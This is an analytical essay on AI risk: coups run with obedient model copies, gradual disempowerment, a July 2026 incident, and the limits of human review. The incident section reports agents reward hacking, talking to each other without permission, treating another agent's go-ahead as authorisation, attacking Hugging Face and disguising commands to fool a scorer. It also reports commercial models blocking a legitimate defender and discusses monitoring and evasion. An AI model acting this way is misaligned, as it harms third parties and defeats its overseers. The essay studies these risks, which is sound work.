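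Suppose a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that all 500 keep quiet is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%. If 500 copies of one model do the work instead, their decisions are not independent. In the extreme case, they all obey or all refuse, so if the model has a 1% chance of refusing, the plot has a 99% chance of staying secret. A government or a large company could easily afford the copies, which at $59,000 each per year would cost about $30 million a year.

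Models sometimes refuse orders, and developers train them to do so. But whoever controls the weights can train the refusals away faster than any ruler could retrain an army. Someone who only rents a model has less control, because the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. The danger is therefore greatest from people who own a powerful model, steal one, or can download one that is good enough.

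*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) predicts that AI run by a handful of giant companies will absorb large parts of economic and social life, and that those companies will either take over governments or come under their control. Obedient AI would not prevent this. The danger depends heavily on which jobs people hand over to AI. A president with a million AI analysts still needs soldiers and police officers to arrest opponents, and if they are human, some of them can refuse. If machines replace them, that check disappears, even if the machines are no smarter.

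### Displacement without hostility

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future in small steps, even if no AI is hostile, AI makes no single great advance, and nobody wants this outcome. Cheap AI labour would be enough to start the process, because when one employer replaces staff with AI to cut costs, competitors have to do the same or lose business.

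People also have political influence partly because others need their work. A strike puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the strikers' work. Governments need citizens to earn money and pay taxes, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Culture has been limited in a similar way, because a society whose beliefs stopped people from feeding themselves would not have lasted. If AI does all the work, an economy could thrive while its culture became steadily worse for people. Losing influence in one of these areas makes it harder for people to keep it in the others.

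The most detailed criticism, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic step unconvincing. People may stop earning wages, but they will still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running a copy, and governments can tax the rest. People would then have most of the money, so AI would have to produce the films, news and ideas people wanted to buy.

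Only a small share of people own much capital, however, and the essay accepts that the process could concentrate power in very few hands, but doubts that those few would lose control as well. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. The essay guesses that everyone losing power to aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. This would be little comfort to most people, who would lose their influence whether power went to aligned AI or to a few humans.

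Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, people could still lose influence to aligned AI because developers are competing with each other. If it means that an AI protects humanity's long-term interests, aligned AI rules out that loss of influence by definition.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors said that even if every person had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might not solve problems that need everyone to cooperate. In an arms race, for example, cleverer diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find cleverer ways to commit themselves to threats. The co-author is unsure whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent, and nobody has good evidence on this important question.

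A simple calculation shows how competition could cause the damage. Suppose 1% of the world's wealth belongs to organisations that let AI make every decision, and this wealth grows by 15% a year. The other 99% stays under close human control and grows by 5%. After 50 years, the organisations run by AI hold about half of the world's wealth. If the growth rates are 100% and 20%, they reach that share in nine years.

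*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects people to notice and change the law. They would have plenty of time to do that in fifty years but might not in nine, especially if the people who benefited most were also writing the laws. The essay also sketches a version of the scenario with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries, in which people choose AI that flatters them and plays down the risks. It describes this version as more convincing than expected.

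*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for the mechanisms they leave out. It finds that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because mass unemployment could cause riots, trade wars or a collapse in spending, any of which could slow the building of data centres. An interruption might give people a chance to change course, but a violent one could itself be a disaster.

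### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents actually worked together against people's wishes. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and on 8 July it started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. By 13 July they had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

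The agents showed no sign of wanting to harm Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that they had a method for producing the right answers within four hours. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got those answers. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

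About 700 agents broke into another company for information, but they were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the agents had no use for the information and the attack did not raise their scores.

An internal research model carried out most of the attack. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold and which accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Both models were capable, but nobody regards them as superintelligent, and human specialists could follow the models' actions once they had the records. By the test suggested earlier, serious harm from actions within an ordinary specialist's competence supports the practical-differences view.

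METR found that by working together, the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. One agent organised much of the work. It handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that took on its tasks often passed parts of them to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, so that the group could learn something.

The agents also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes one complaining that another group was blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents often did worse than a single agent with the same budget. The July agents had large budgets and a problem they could attack from many directions at once, and those conditions suit large groups of agents much better.

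OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour. The agents looked for unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. They hardly ever gave up, they communicated without permission, and they adopted goals from each other. In one case, an agent recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised and stopped. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated that message as permission.

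Other agents saw what was happening, called it unethical and left. The agents mostly ran on the same model, so sharing weights evidently did not make them all behave the same way. Their circumstances also mattered. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Deployment mattered as much as aims. OpenAI had left out many of the protections it gives customers. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This is OpenAI's own measurement of a problem it already knew about, so it may overstate how well such protections would work against the next problem. It still suggests that the same weights can be fairly safe in one setting and dangerous in another.

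Hugging Face's staff contained the attack with help from AI. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the intruders. Staff then removed them, closed the flaws they had used and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face also used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company had to run GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers.

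OpenAI took longer to react. Its agents kept working their way into its systems until 19 July, when staff investigated a security alert and began stopping the runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how important the board was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

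The agents were also not trying very hard to escape human control. Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Many stopped on 12 July, before OpenAI noticed the attack, and METR does not know why so many stopped at once. So the incident shows that people can defeat several hundred agents that have a narrow aim and little interest in hiding, but it is much weaker evidence that people could defeat a group that wanted to remain undetected.

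Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She expects agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within six months. They could then recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to catch them. A commenter replied that the usual ways for AI to defeat humanity, such as robot armies or new weapons, would mostly not exist by then. Cotra's forecast covers only the hidden operation, which would be an early step. "Halfway" is an impression, not a measurement, and the agents had no plan to outlast their test and no resources of their own.

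### Review at machine speed

The investigation shows how hard it is for people to check this much AI work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review as well as the messages. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 15 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files, which the agents produced in less than a week. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

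Checking work as it happens is harder still. About ten people reading at ordinary speed could keep up with one copy of GPT-6 Astra, so round-the-clock review would take 42 people working 40-hour weeks. A million copies would need 42 million reviewers. Aguirre proposes legal limits on the computing used to run AI, partly to stop it from operating too quickly. Such limits would help reviewers, but a company or country that ignored them would get its work done sooner.

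People don't have to read everything. If they check a random 1% of actions, they will almost certainly miss a harmful plan that needs only one action. If the plan takes 300 actions that a reviewer would recognise as wrong, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Large conspiracies are therefore easier to detect than small ones, whether the members are people or AI. But somebody also has to understand the warning and have the authority to act on it, and OpenAI failed at this step in May.

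AI can do much of the checking. OpenAI has monitoring programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and alert staff to anything suspicious, but it was not running them on this test. It estimates that the current versions would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved the programs using what it learned from the incident. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. One copy of GPT-6 Astra could write 72,000 words in that time.

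More time would not solve every problem, because the record may be false. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands as other commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it saw were small tests that were easy to notice, and they were meant to fool the scorer, not human readers. But the investigators relied on these same transcripts as their main evidence.

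Identical copies also make it harder to learn from mistakes. If a hospital hires 1,000 nurses and one in 1,000 nurses is dangerous, it can expect about one dangerous nurse, and it can dismiss that person and improve its checks. If it instead uses 1,000 copies of a model that has a one-in-1,000 chance of having a dangerous aim, most likely none of the copies is dangerous, but if one is, they all are. This makes the worst case far worse, even though the average number of dangerous workers is the same.

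Using models from several companies would spread the risk, but perhaps not by much. Amodei warns that AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so the methods may fail in similar ways, and many products may depend on a few underlying models. One update can correct a flaw in every copy, but only after the developer finds it.

### Whether the differences could reduce conflict

Preston Estep argued in 2025 that predictions of AI takeover rely too much on imagining AI as a kind of person. He listed eight differences between humans and digital AI, and thought most of them could make conflict less likely. Many human conflicts do arise from needs that computer programs don't share. Programs don't need farmland or compete for partners, and because they don't grow old, they have less reason to hurry.

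*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, agrees with him about one common mistake. It rejects the idea that AI will take revenge for being made to work without pay, since a machine can be very intelligent without having anything like resentment. It warns of indifference instead. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without disliking him or wanting to prove itself, and an AI could likewise harm people as a side effect of some other aim. The July attack fits this description well, because Hugging Face was in the way of a better score.

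Several of the practical differences could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A program that can be restored from a backup may have less reason to resist being switched off, but it also has less reason to avoid risks. In July, some agents gave up their own runs to help the group, which made the group more dangerous to everybody outside it.

Patience can likewise make an AI safer or more dangerous. An AI that never ages can wait for a peaceful agreement, or it can wait until people depend on it too much to switch it off.

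AI systems need electricity, chips and land for data centres. People want some of the same resources, and the number of AI copies can grow much faster than a human population. Competition with people might be minor at a million copies but substantial at ten billion, even if none of the copies wished anyone harm.

Estep's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt scenarios in which AI hates people or fears death as humans do. It gives less reason to doubt that a system could do harm by pursuing a badly chosen goal, and hardly any to doubt that a person could give an obedient system harmful orders, since that person still has all the usual human motives.
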